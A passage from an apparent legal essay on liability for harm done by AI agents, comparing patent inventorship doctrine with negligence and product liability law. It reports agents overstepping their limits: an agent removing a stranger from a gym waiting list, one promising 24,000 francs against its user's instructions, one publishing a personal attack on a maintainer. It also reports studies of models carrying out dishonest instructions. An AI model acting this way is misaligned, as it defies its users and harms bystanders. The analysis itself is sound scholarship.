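But these goals left the machine less choice than they seem to. In the die-roll task, the only way to earn more than the honest amount was to report a false number, so anyone who told the machine to put profit first knew more or less what it would do. A court could treat that as intent, because the person was practically certain of the result. Goals like "get me to Davos" or "book my workouts" are different because there are many honest ways to reach them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people like to avoid spelling out a dishonest act, but weaker evidence about users who truly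 don't know what their agent will do.

A human assistant might refuse to take such a hint. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually reject behaviour like that of Andrew's agent, which still leaves some chance that a dishonest user will succeed.

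### When an open instruction is careless

A victim can argue that the vague instruction was itself negligent. An employer can be at fault for giving a human assistant ambiguous orders for a risky job, and the same reasoning applies to a user instructing an AI agent. The user would then be responsible for giving the agent a goal and some access with too little guidance, even though the agent chose the harmful step.

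The user is responsible on this basis only if a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen that the agent, in pursuing this goal with this access, might harm someone in roughly the way it did. The user must also have failed to take some sensible precaution. They do not have to have foreseen the exact step, so Andrew did not need to know that the booking software had a flaw.

Andrew's waiting-list request comes fairly close to meeting this test. He was asking for something that normally disadvantages other people, so harm to the people ahead of him was easy to foresee. His agent had also already got around the gym's limit on advance bookings. If he had noticed this before he asked about the waiting list, he had good reason to expect the agent to break another rule. He could also easily have told it not to touch other people's bookings. The stranger's loss was probably too small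 for anyone to sue over, but the same reasoning would apply to a hospital waiting list.

His first request is much easier to defend. People book gym classes all the time without harming anyone, and nothing about the task suggested that the agent would need to get around the rules.

Users also ought to foresee more as warnings become more common. The Australian Signals Directorate now advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve what they do, particularly where other people are involved. It also warns that ambiguous instructions make unsafe actions more likely. A user who ignored this advice in 2027 would find it harder than Andrew to claim surprise.

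A jury might be more forgiving. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the goal-only user 42.4 out of 100 for foreseeability in the second study, 25.1 when a developer was also at fault, and 17.9 when the story split the AI in two. However, "generate money quickly" doesn't hint that anyone is in the way, unlike a request to move up a queue, so participants might well have expected more foresight from Andrew.

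Setting the standard too low is also a danger. Anyone who follows the news knows that agents sometimes break rules. If that general knowledge were enough to prove carelessness, almost everyone who gave an agent a goal would be careless, and users would in effect face strict liability for relying on the ability that makes agents useful. A court should therefore look for something that made this task or agent riskier than usual, such as an obstacle with no honest way around it, access to other people's money or data, or earlier misbehaviour that the user knew about.

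The negligence argument should be strongest against deliberately vague users. Someone who avoids naming the means because he expects the agent to do something illegal has foreseen the harm. He would owe compensation despite his vagueness, though he may still fare better on punitive damages and insurance than a user who spelled out the crime.

An honest user can protect himself by setting specific limits. "Leave other people's bookings alone" rules out a harmful means without choosing another, so the user takes more care without making the agent's plan his own. Courts should distinguish such limits from choices of means, because users would have a reason to leave out warnings if every added instruction counted as a share in the plan. Written limits don't always work, though. Heyneman's agent went against his instructions, so a careful user may also need to check what the agent is about to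 do.

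## Carrying out an idea, and approving the result

Once someone has settled on the means, the remaining choices are whether to carry them out and whether to let them take effect. A person gets almost no credit for either choice under patent law, but can be held liable for both under tort law.

### Doing the work

An inventor can reduce an invention to practice by building it and showing that it works. Mukherjee and Chang explain that filing a patent application also counts if it describes the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A person who only builds someone else's complete idea isn't an inventor, so the machinist who made the pump gets wages rather than a share of the patent, however difficult the machining was.

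The USPTO's 2024 guidance applied this to AI in its third principle, under which carrying out an invention is not, by itself, a significant enough contribution to make someone an inventor. The rule still applies after the guidance's withdrawal because, as Rich and Borella (2025) point out, the old and new versions rest on the same court decisions.

One of those decisions is the Federal Circuit's *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), although it dealt with a slightly different question. Walter Fiers claimed priority for the DNA that codes for beta-interferon, a protein that helps human tissue resist viruses. In September 1979 he had told two American scientists about a method for isolating the DNA, and he argued that any skilled person could have followed it. The court held that having a workable method for getting the DNA, however easy, was not the same as having an idea of the DNA itself. Fiers did not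 yet know the sequence, and a Japanese team filed it two weeks before he did. The judges worried that people would otherwise try to patent research plans.

A user with a very reliable agent is in much the same position as Fiers, because typing the request is only a method for getting what she wants.

### When the idea arrives with the result

Sometimes nobody can have the complete idea until an experiment succeeds. The Federal Circuit's *Amgen, Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co.* (1991) concerned two companies that had raced to isolate the human gene for erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates red blood cell production and can treat anaemia. In 1981 Fritsch, a scientist at Genetics Institute, thought of searching a library of human DNA with two sets of short probes, which covered every sequence that might match parts of the gene. Fu-Kuen Lin of Amgen isolated the gene with this kind of search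 in September 1983, eight months before Fritsch did. Genetics Institute argued that Fritsch had the idea first.

The court disagreed. Several companies had tried Fritsch's approach without success, and one expert testified that even in 1983 the chance of finding the gene was no better than 50%. Fritsch had a goal and a possible method, but neither man had a definite idea of the gene until he had isolated it. Conception and reduction to practice therefore happened at the same moment, and Lin isolated the gene first.

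Routine execution is still hard to tell from an unfinished search. The University of California and the Broad Institute have fought for years over who first conceived a form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that works in eukaryotic cells, the type found in plants and animals. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit sent the case back to the patent office's appeal board because the board had wrongly required the California scientists to know that their invention would work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP*. The board ruled against California again in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP* (2026) reports that the board thought the California scientists were still exploring options at the time they claimed to have had the idea. Other laboratories had made the system work from California's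 published experiments, but the board found those laboratories more capable than an ordinary skilled worker, so their success didn't show that only routine work remained.

Agents often find their methods by trial too. After Andrew's agent removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list, it told him it had "tested this", and before that attempt he had no particular reason to think the booking software would allow it. In Davos, the terms of the sponsorship came out of a negotiation. In both cases, the harmful step seems to have become definite only as the agent carried it out, which is a further reason to think that neither user had it in mind beforehand. The Davos agent found a sponsorship within a single night, but by the board's reasoning, quick success may only show that the agent was unusually capable.

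Amgen differs from the agent's case because Lin saw and understood his result, so a person had the idea as soon as the experiment worked. When an agent finds a method while its user is asleep, no person has the idea. The exception for unpredictable fields can't make a person the author of the harmful step, but it does suggest that a court should look beyond the original instruction. Anyone who learned what the agent had found and let it continue had the act in mind from then on. Andrew now knows how his agent moves him up a waiting list. If he makes the same request next week without ruling that method out, he is close to ordering a cancellation, even though his words are as vague as before.

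Trial and error also raises a problem in tort law that it doesn't raise in patent law. Lin's failed searches harmed nobody, but an agent that experiments on a live booking system can harm a stranger the first time it succeeds. Letting it experiment there may be careless in itself, regardless of who thought of the method.

### The missing executor

In tort law, the person who physically does the harm is normally the first to be liable, and it is no defence that the idea came from someone else. A courier who runs over a pedestrian while rushing to meet his employer's deadline is liable himself, even if his employer is liable too. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the tool that carried out the hack similarly.

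Suppose Heyneman had hired a human fixer to get him into Davos, and she had promised the 24,000 francs against his instructions. He could claim his losses from her, because a legal agent who exceeds her instructions generally has to compensate the client for the resulting loss. The organisers might also have a claim against her, since she had represented that she could commit him to the payment.

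With Tasklet, there is no fixer to sue. Unless a court assigns the fixer's share of the responsibility to someone else, it stays with whoever has already lost money. Heyneman would bear his extra costs, and the organisers would bear any cost of relying on a sponsor who couldn't pay. This is a poor default because it depends on who lost money rather than on what anyone did.

It makes more sense to assign the fixer's role to whoever allowed the agent to take the step unchecked. She would have been the last person able to stop the promise, and with an agent, the last chance for a person to stop it comes when someone sets the agent's permissions. Yao divides the fault in the Davos case similarly. The developer or deployer may be liable if the product let the agent message outsiders, negotiate and agree to payments without a spending cap, limited authority or a confirmation step. Heyneman may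 share the fault if he knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

A human fixer who might owe 24,000 francs out of her own pocket has a good reason to wake her client before she promises the money. An agent has no money to lose, so it will stop and ask only if someone builds or configures it to. The missing executor may not matter much for compensation, because a human fixer might not have been able to pay either, and victims usually prefer to sue a company.

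### Recognising an invention is not making one

Patent law gives little credit to a person who merely sees that a result is good. The Federal Circuit's *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010) concerned a process for making a chemical used in insulating foam. Honeywell hired a Russian research centre to work on the process. The Russian engineers sent a full report in July 1994, and Honeywell repeated their experiments in the United States early the next year. When Solvay later sued over its own patent on the process, Honeywell argued that the patent was invalid because Honeywell had invented the process first.

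The trial judge agreed, reasoning that once Honeywell had read the instructions, it had a definite and permanent idea of the invention and appreciated what it had. The Federal Circuit reversed because Honeywell had only reproduced what others had invented. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *First Invented in a Foreign Country and Later Invented Again* (2010) quotes the court's reason, that originality is "inherent to the notion of conception".

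Solvay suggests that a user doesn't become the inventor of an AI system's finished design just by understanding it completely. The USPTO cited the case in 2024 when it warned that a person who merely recognises an AI system's output as an invention is not necessarily its inventor. Its 2025 guidance takes a similar position on new plant varieties, whose inventor must have helped to create the plant as well as appreciating and reproducing it. But Honeywell took its idea from other people, who were the real inventors. A court might be more generous to a user who takes an idea from an AI system, because she displaces no human inventor.

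Liability should not follow the same rule, because approving an agent's plan would then create no liability for an approver who had not come up with it. A person who approves a payment before it goes out decides whether it happens, whereas Honeywell's appreciation of the process did not change who had invented it.

### Mata v. Avianca

In some settings, passing on a machine's output unchecked is a wrong in itself. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in 2023. When the airline Avianca asked the court to dismiss Roberto Mata's injury suit, his lawyers filed a brief that cited judicial opinions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had done the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without reading any of the cases. As Yao recounts, the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting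 the fake cases and continuing to defend them after others questioned whether they existed. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm.

Neither the lawyers nor anyone else conceived the fake opinions. The court could still hold the lawyers responsible because an American lawyer who signs a court filing vouches that he has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. LoDuca's approval alone was enough to make him responsible, since he signed the brief but did none of its research.

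The penalty was for breaching a duty to the court, so the judge didn't have to decide how much anyone had lost, or whether OpenAI should pay part of it. Yao argues that OpenAI's liability would depend on how the product presented the citations. If it displayed invented cases as though it had retrieved them from a database, with no warning or source, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified and told the lawyers to check a legal database, the lawyers would bear most of the blame.

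Applying the *Mata* standard to everyone who uses an agent would be a stretch. Judges and opposing lawyers rely on a lawyer's signature, and the profession exists partly to make that reliance safe. Nobody relies on Heyneman in that way when he lets an agent send text messages. An ordinary user who passes on an agent's work unchecked should be liable only if a reasonable person would have checked it. That depends on what was at stake and how easy the check was.

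### How much an approval should count

Suppose Tasklet had woken Heyneman, named the organisers, described the sponsorship and asked whether to promise them 24,000 francs, and he had pressed "yes". He still wouldn't have conceived the deal, but he would have agreed to it after seeing every harmful element. He could hardly ask Shortwave to cover the cost afterwards. If Tasklet had only asked him to "confirm Davos arrangements", his "yes" should count for very little. Yao would require an agent to describe the planned act and obtain confirmation before doing anything irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties.

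Even a person who makes an informed decision to approve an action gives up only their own claims. If Andrew's agent had asked whether to cancel the stranger's place and he had said yes, he would have wronged the stranger, who had not agreed to it. The stranger could still argue that the agent's developer should never have offered Andrew that choice.

A blanket permission at set-up is harder to assess, because the user agrees before anyone knows what the agent will do. Yao describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The operator had reportedly given the agent wide freedom to find bugs, propose changes, respond to other people and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the post before it appeared. Letting the agent write blog posts doesn't necessarily mean the operator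 agreed to this one.

In Yao's view, a user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, provided the waiver was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But permission to send replies autonomously would not excuse a product that invents and sends defamatory claims about someone. This seems right, and it implies that a court should read the setting's wording closely. If Heyneman switched off a control labelled "ask before sending messages", he accepted the risk of clumsy or embarrassing messages, but it is much less clear that he accepted the risk of a five-figure promise. A setting that mentioned contracts and payments would count more heavily against him, particularly given his experience with agents.

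Approval can mean just as little when a person approves every step. A reviewer who clears 300 steps an hour has twelve seconds for each, including time to work out what the agent is trying to do. People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias), and a long run of harmless requests probably makes this worse. The requests may also miss important actions. Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can ask for approval before they run commands or use the network, which controls technical risks. But a reviewer could approve a hundred file edits while the agent promises someone money in an email that didn't require approval.

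A reviewer can lack expertise as well as time. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a non-expert who uses an AI system to write code and can't see the security flaws in it. Even if she studied the code all day, her approval would be almost no evidence that it was safe.

### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong under such an arrangement, the reviewer is easy to blame because her name is on the approval. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it.

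Mukherjee and Chang illustrate the idea with *People v. Riad*, in which a Tesla driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. The example is debatable, because a driver can watch the road and brake, and Tesla told drivers to keep watching while Autopilot was on. This driver probably had more control than a clerk with twelve seconds per decision, so blaming him isn't obviously unfair.

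Mukherjee and Chang see moral crumple zones as another reason to prefer strict or no-fault liability. But courts could avoid much of the problem within negligence law by asking what a competent person could have caught with the reviewer's time, information and power to intervene. If such a person could have caught nothing, the approval should not count against the reviewer, and the court should ask who designed the review. An employer who gives a clerk 300 approvals an hour has made a careless staffing decision. A user who works alone and clicks "yes" without reading has less of an excuse, because he sets his own pace, but the developer may still share the fault if the product buried one dangerous request among hundreds of trivial ones.

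If courts treated every click as consent, the easiest way for developers to avoid liability would be to ask for approval constantly, and users would consider each request less carefully. Courts would encourage developers to ask less often, and about more important things, by giving weight only to approvals that a person could realistically have refused.

If the agent in Davos had been required to ask before promising money, it might have asked Heyneman only one question that night. Heyneman would have been asleep, and the businessman might have withdrawn the offer by morning. Such delays are a real drawback of requiring approval, since people use agents partly so that work can continue without them. Here the drawback would have been small, because Heyneman didn't have 24,000 francs.

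## The developer's contribution

Somebody at Shortwave decided what Tasklet could do without asking for permission, though probably nobody there was thinking about Davos when the company built it. Patent law gives almost no credit for this kind of contribution, so a company that makes a tool rarely shares in what its customers invent with it. However, the company may well have to pay if the tool injures someone.

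### Sharing in an invention

Under American law, people can be joint inventors even if they never worked in the same place or at the same time. Under the three Pannu factors, each must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice, make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known. A machinist who only builds someone else's pump does not qualify under the first factor. The USPTO explained in 2024 that "reduction to practice" there covers cases like the erythropoietin gene, where nobody had the idea until the experiment worked.

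A person who fails any one of the factors is not an inventor. In *HIP v. Hormel* (2023), David Howard of the equipment maker Unitherm said he had suggested preheating bacon in an infrared oven as part of a precooking method. The patent's description mentioned infrared only once, as an alternative to a microwave, and the Federal Circuit held that his contribution was too small to satisfy the second factor.

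A case about cancer drugs is more encouraging for people who supply only part of what an invention needs. In the early 1990s Tasuku Honjo of Kyoto University discovered PD-1, a receptor that restrains T-cells. Gordon Freeman of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Clive Wood of the company Genetics Institute found PD-L1, a molecule that activates the receptor. Freeman had first found it in 1998 by searching a database for sequences like one he already knew, and two of the twelve matches came from human ovarian tumours. Freeman and Wood also found that antibodies could lift the restraint on T-cells, and Freeman's tests confirmed that many tumours carry PD-L1, which helps them evade the immune system.

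The three scientists exchanged data and materials for about two years. Honjo then stopped sharing his newest results, and in 2002 he applied for patents on treating cancer by blocking PD-1 or PD-L1, without naming the other two. They had left him out of their own application in 1999. The drug company Ono, which had acquired Honjo's rights, argued that the treatment idea came from mouse experiments in which neither American took part. It also argued that their earlier findings no longer counted, because the collaborators had published them before anyone conceived the treatment.

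Judge Lourie (2020), who dissented over T-cells in the AZT case, rejected both arguments in *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute v. Ono Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd*. He held that a joint inventor does not have to take part in every experiment that leads to the idea, and that publishing part of the work along the way does not erase the inventor's contribution. Kim, Specht and Ferrill (2020) describe the Americans' findings as building blocks of the invention.

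Freeman, Wood and Honjo were working together on one problem, and Lourie wrote that "[c]ollaboration and concerted effort are what result in joint inventorship". A company that sells access to a trained model has not usually collaborated with the stranger who uses it, so supplying the model may not make the company a joint inventor, even if the model seems to be a building block too. In IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (2025), a researcher finds a new medicine with a specialised model, and the model's developer turns out to be a joint inventor and part-owner of the patent even though the two have never met. The lack of collaboration makes this scenario less likely than the title suggests.

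### Maverick and the transaxle

The USPTO's 2024 guidance left more room for that scenario. Under its fourth principle, which drew on *Dana-Farber*, a person who develops an essential building block may be an inventor without being present for the later work. In some situations, this could include someone who designs, builds or trains an AI system for a specific problem to get a particular solution. The fifth principle, which the office took from the dog harness case, is that simply owning or overseeing the system does not make someone an inventor.

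The office illustrated the principles with five scenarios about a transaxle, a part that combines a vehicle's gearbox and axle. IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024) describes all five. Ruth and Morgan, who own a business that makes remote-controlled cars, ask a free online AI system to create an original transaxle for one of the cars.

| Scenario | What happens | Who is an inventor |
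|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI produces a design, which Ruth and Morgan agree should work | Nobody |
| 2 | Morgan builds it exactly as drawn, from well-known materials | Nobody |
| 3 | They ask for alternatives, pick one, find that it needs changes and experiment until it works | Ruth and Morgan |
| 4 | The AI suggests an ordinary material for their improved design | Ruth and Morgan |
| 5 | Maverick, the engineer who oversaw the AI system's creation and training, enters the story | Not Maverick |

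Maverick had trained the system on documents from many fields and knew of no particular problem with transaxles in model cars. The company that trained Tasklet's language model is in the same position regarding Davos.

A second example, the USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, shows what more a developer would have to do to count as an inventor. Lauren, a university data scientist, trains a general model that predicts how strongly a compound will bind to a protein. Raghu, an AI expert, uses it to rank about 20,000 compounds for Marisa, a professor looking for a prostate cancer drug. Marisa and a colleague then chemically modify the best candidate into a new drug. Neither Lauren nor Raghu is an inventor of it, because Lauren did not have Marisa's problem in mind and Raghu only did what any skilled person would have done.

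In the other version of the story, Raghu and Marisa build a new model together because promising compounds keep failing in trials. She chooses five properties that a successful drug should have, and he designs and trains the model to optimise for them. Raghu and Marisa are both inventors of the new compound the model then produces, although neither had its structure in mind beforehand.

The same distinction could apply to harmful acts. Suppose Andrew had got his place on the waiting list by using an agent that a company built to remove other people from bookings. The company would not have known which gym or which stranger, just as Raghu did not know which compound. But it would have had that kind of harmful act in mind, and a court could reasonably treat it as sharing in the conception. OpenClaw's creator is much more like Maverick than like this company.

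Many products would fall in between. IPKat points out that there may be only a fine line between designing a system for a specific problem and designing it for a more general one. An agent sold for "getting into full classes" might watch for cancellations or cause them, and the advertising alone would not show which the developer intended.

The office withdrew the guidance in November 2025, and its *Artificial intelligence resources* page now lists both examples among archived materials that are no longer current. The withdrawal matters less for developers than for lone users, because the Pannu factors still apply when several people are involved, such as a developer's engineer and a customer. *Dana-Farber* also remains good law. Maverick would almost certainly still fail the test. Raghu's position is less certain, because the structure of the compound came from the model, and the new guidance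 does not specify how much of the complete idea the people involved must have had between them.

### Leaving an inventor out

An American patent can be entirely invalid because it omits a joint inventor. Fortress Iron, which sells railings, had two patents on preassembled panels of vertical cable. According to IP Update's *Where's Waldo?* (2026), two people at Fortress had worked on the design with Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, employees of another company that helped Fortress with quality control. Huang and Lin had proposed changes to deal with the tension in the cables, but the patents named only the two people at Fortress. In January 2021 Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement, and Digger learned about Huang and Lin during the case.

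A court can add a missing inventor to a patent, but only after giving notice and a chance to be heard to everyone the statute calls a "party concerned". Fortress had Lin added but could not find Huang. It argued that Huang did not need notice because being named could only benefit him. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit disagreed in April 2026, in another opinion by Judge Lourie, because nobody could know whether Huang would benefit and the statute required notice either way. Since Fortress could not correct the error, both patents were invalid.

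Fortress Iron asked the court to reconsider in May. Its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) states that the company had by then found Huang and asked the patent office to add him. It also argues that Huang has no remaining interest to protect, because his rights belonged to his employer under Chinese law and the employer transferred them to Fortress. The company thinks the ruling gives every joint inventor a "de facto kill switch", since an engineer who moved to a competitor could refuse to be named and so destroy a patent her new employer was accused of infringing. The judges did not explicitly recognise a right to refuse, so this is only Fortress's reading of what their reasoning implies.

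The ruling makes it riskier to leave out a developer who did contribute. If Raghu had worked for an AI company and Marisa's university had patented the compound in her name alone, a competitor that wanted to sell the drug would have a strong reason to investigate how the model was built. If it discovered Raghu's contribution, the university would have to find him and any other engineers who helped shape the system for this problem. Some might have changed jobs, and contributors to an open-source project might have used only pseudonyms. Users of a general-purpose model have much less to worry about because developers in Maverick's position are not inventors.

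Crowell's *Who Invented That?* (2026) advises patent owners to watch for inventorship issues when they use AI, since the system itself may have made a patentable contribution. This may be a problem for them because they cannot name the system as an inventor. Under the 2024 guidance, if no person had significantly contributed to a claim, the applicant had to cancel or amend it.

Copying the rule about missing inventors into tort law would be a mistake. A victim who couldn't trace the company that trained a model would then lose her claim against the company that sold her the agent, even if the seller had plainly been careless.

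### Defective products

Product liability is the part of tort law that covers injuries from defective goods. A victim can win against a company that knew nothing about her or the act that hurt her, so Maverick's ignorance of transaxles would be a weak defence. Details vary between American states, but most courts recognise three kinds of defect. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines them in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

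A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The seller is liable no matter how careful it was. This category rarely suits software, because every copy is the same. A victim might argue that an agent departs from its intended design whenever it breaks the developer's published rules. Courts would probably resist this argument, because the developer made the copy as it meant to and the fault lay in how it had trained the model.

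A product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. In some states, including California, a victim can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An obvious alternative design for Tasklet is to have it stop and ask before promising anyone money. A court would weigh the losses this prevents against the cost and the delays to users. This is close to asking whether the company was careless, although lawyers often call product liability "strict".

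A *warning defect* exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Andrew Lee's comment to CBS that his company does not yet recommend agents for shopping would be a stronger warning if users saw it on the screen before an agent began to negotiate. But a warning does not necessarily excuse a poor design, such as one that lacks an inexpensive check that would have prevented the harm.

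The product must be reasonably safe for foreseeable uses, including some careless ones. Lee himself said conflicting instructions can cause problems like Heyneman's, so Shortwave would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a muddled prompt. Users who tire of confirmation requests will also predictably turn them off. A user who rewrites the software to remove a safeguard, or uses it to commit fraud, is a less sympathetic claimant. A fraudster's victim might still have a claim against the developer if the misuse was easy to foresee and prevent.

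Finally, the defect must have caused the harm. The test is often whether the safer design would have prevented the harm. In Davos it very probably would have, because Heyneman had good reason to refuse even if he had woken in time to answer.

Even so, Heyneman would probably lose a product liability claim. American courts generally limit these claims to injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Someone who has only lost money normally has to rely on the contract, or sometimes on negligence, and software contracts often restrict what a customer can recover. The stranger on the gym's waiting list has the same difficulty, because losing a place in a queue is neither an injury nor property damage in the usual sense. So the rules that work best for holding a remote developer liable don't cover many of the mistakes agents are most likely to make, such as those involving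 purchases, bookings and promises.

### Are AI systems products?

American courts have traditionally distinguished between a thing and the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after they relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that they could not bring a product liability claim over the book's contents. Chatbot makers can similarly argue that their systems produce only words.

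*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this argument. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

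The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, after Garcia alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. So both Shortwave and the company that trained Tasklet's model could face claims. The model's supplier would have a good defence if the model was sound and the problem was how much Shortwave allowed it to do. The supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for someone else's bad design unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component.

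The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling and can decide for themselves in similar cases against other companies. In August 2025, for example, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California over the design of ChatGPT and its lack of warnings.

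An agent should be easier to treat as a product than a chatbot is. The complaint about Heyneman's agent would concern the permissions and controls that let it commit him to a payment without a safeguard, rather than the ideas in its messages. Judge Conway's distinction would class that as a complaint about design.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled the question with its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985, but an agent released before that date could come under the new rules if its developer later changes it substantially, including through a software update.

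Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would normally cover a volunteer who contributes code to a project like OpenClaw. A company that builds the same code into a paid service would be responsible for defects in the service, including those in the volunteer's code.

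The Directive's definition of "manufacturer" covers a company that develops a product, has one made, or sells one under its own name. Shortwave would be the manufacturer of Tasklet, and the company that trained the model could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. A business that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. This could apply to a deployer that retrains a model for its own purposes. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

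A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after its release, and the safety-related cybersecurity rules that apply to it. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help:

- A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The same applies if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
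- A court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that what she has to prove is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of them.

Suppose a family asks an agent to free up space on a laptop and it permanently deletes ten years of photographs. The Directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes, so the family could claim for the loss of the photographs. They would probably argue that the agent had obviously malfunctioned, and the loss of files is typical of an agent that deletes without checking. The developer could reply that the agent had done what the family asked. A court would then have to decide what level of care people are entitled to expect from an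 agent with access to their files.

The developer could raise several defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence isn't available for defects that come from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, but its own ignorance isn't enough. This defence would be weak here because the risk that agents will delete the wrong files is well known.

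Heyneman's claim would also fail under this law, even if he lived in the EU. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Companies cannot claim, and neither can people whose damaged property was only for professional use.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's government, for instance, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's existing act. If a country is late, a victim there cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. National laws will still differ after every country has acted, because a state can, under certain conditions, remove the defence for undiscoverable defects, as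 Finland and Luxembourg did under the old rules.

### Control over safeguards

The patent tests and product liability give different answers about the same companies:

| Party | Joint inventor of what a user's agent produces? | Liable if a defect injures someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains a general-purpose model | No one there, normally | Possibly, as maker of a component |
| Company that builds a general-purpose agent | No one there, normally | Yes, if the design or warnings are defective |
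| Engineer who builds a system with a user for one problem | Probably | Usually the employer, if it sells the system |

A developer might complain that this is unfair, because it may have to pay damages if its agent injures someone, while a customer who finds a valuable drug with the agent's help can own the patent. One answer is that developers can include the expected cost of accidents in the price of their products and ask for a share of future inventions by contract.

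Solving a problem and preventing a harm require different knowledge. Maverick could not help design a transaxle for a model car without knowing what was wrong with the existing ones. But Shortwave did not need to have heard of the World Economic Forum to make its agent ask before promising money. The same check would work for a conference in Davos, a car in Ohio or a timeshare in Spain. A developer can therefore be responsible for a missing safeguard even when it is too remote from an act to deserve credit for it.

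Developers are also often the only people who can provide the safeguard. A user can write "don't spend anything" in the prompt, but Heyneman's agent went against its instructions. A limit in the surrounding software works even when the model misreads the prompt, and adding it once protects every customer.

The company that trained Tasklet's model could have taught it to be cautious about money, but it may not have known that Shortwave would let the model negotiate unsupervised. Shortwave decided which tools the agent had and what it could do with them. It therefore had more useful control over the Davos promise, and it should bear more of any blame that falls on developers. If a model helped a user build a weapon through conversation alone, the company that trained it would have had most of the control.

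Developers also can't control everything their agents do, because nobody yet knows how to train a model that never goes against an instruction. American design defect law allows for this, since the victim normally has to point to a reasonable alternative design. For payments, a simple check outside the model would be enough. It is much harder to think of an alternative for the agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer, other than having a person read every post before it appears. A developer's control over safeguards is therefore a good reason to hold it liable for leaving out a workable check, but a poor reason to hold it liable for every bad decision its model makes.

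A developer might respond to such a rule by giving up control. It could publish the model for anyone to download, or let users set every permission and leave the rest to them. Courts can treat the decision to hand over control as part of the design. For example, a company makes a design choice when it lets an inexperienced user turn off every safeguard with one click. This approach has a limit, because a company cannot recall every copy of a published model, and a hobbyist who removes its safeguards may be the only person who could have prevented what happens next.

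### When the developer is also the user

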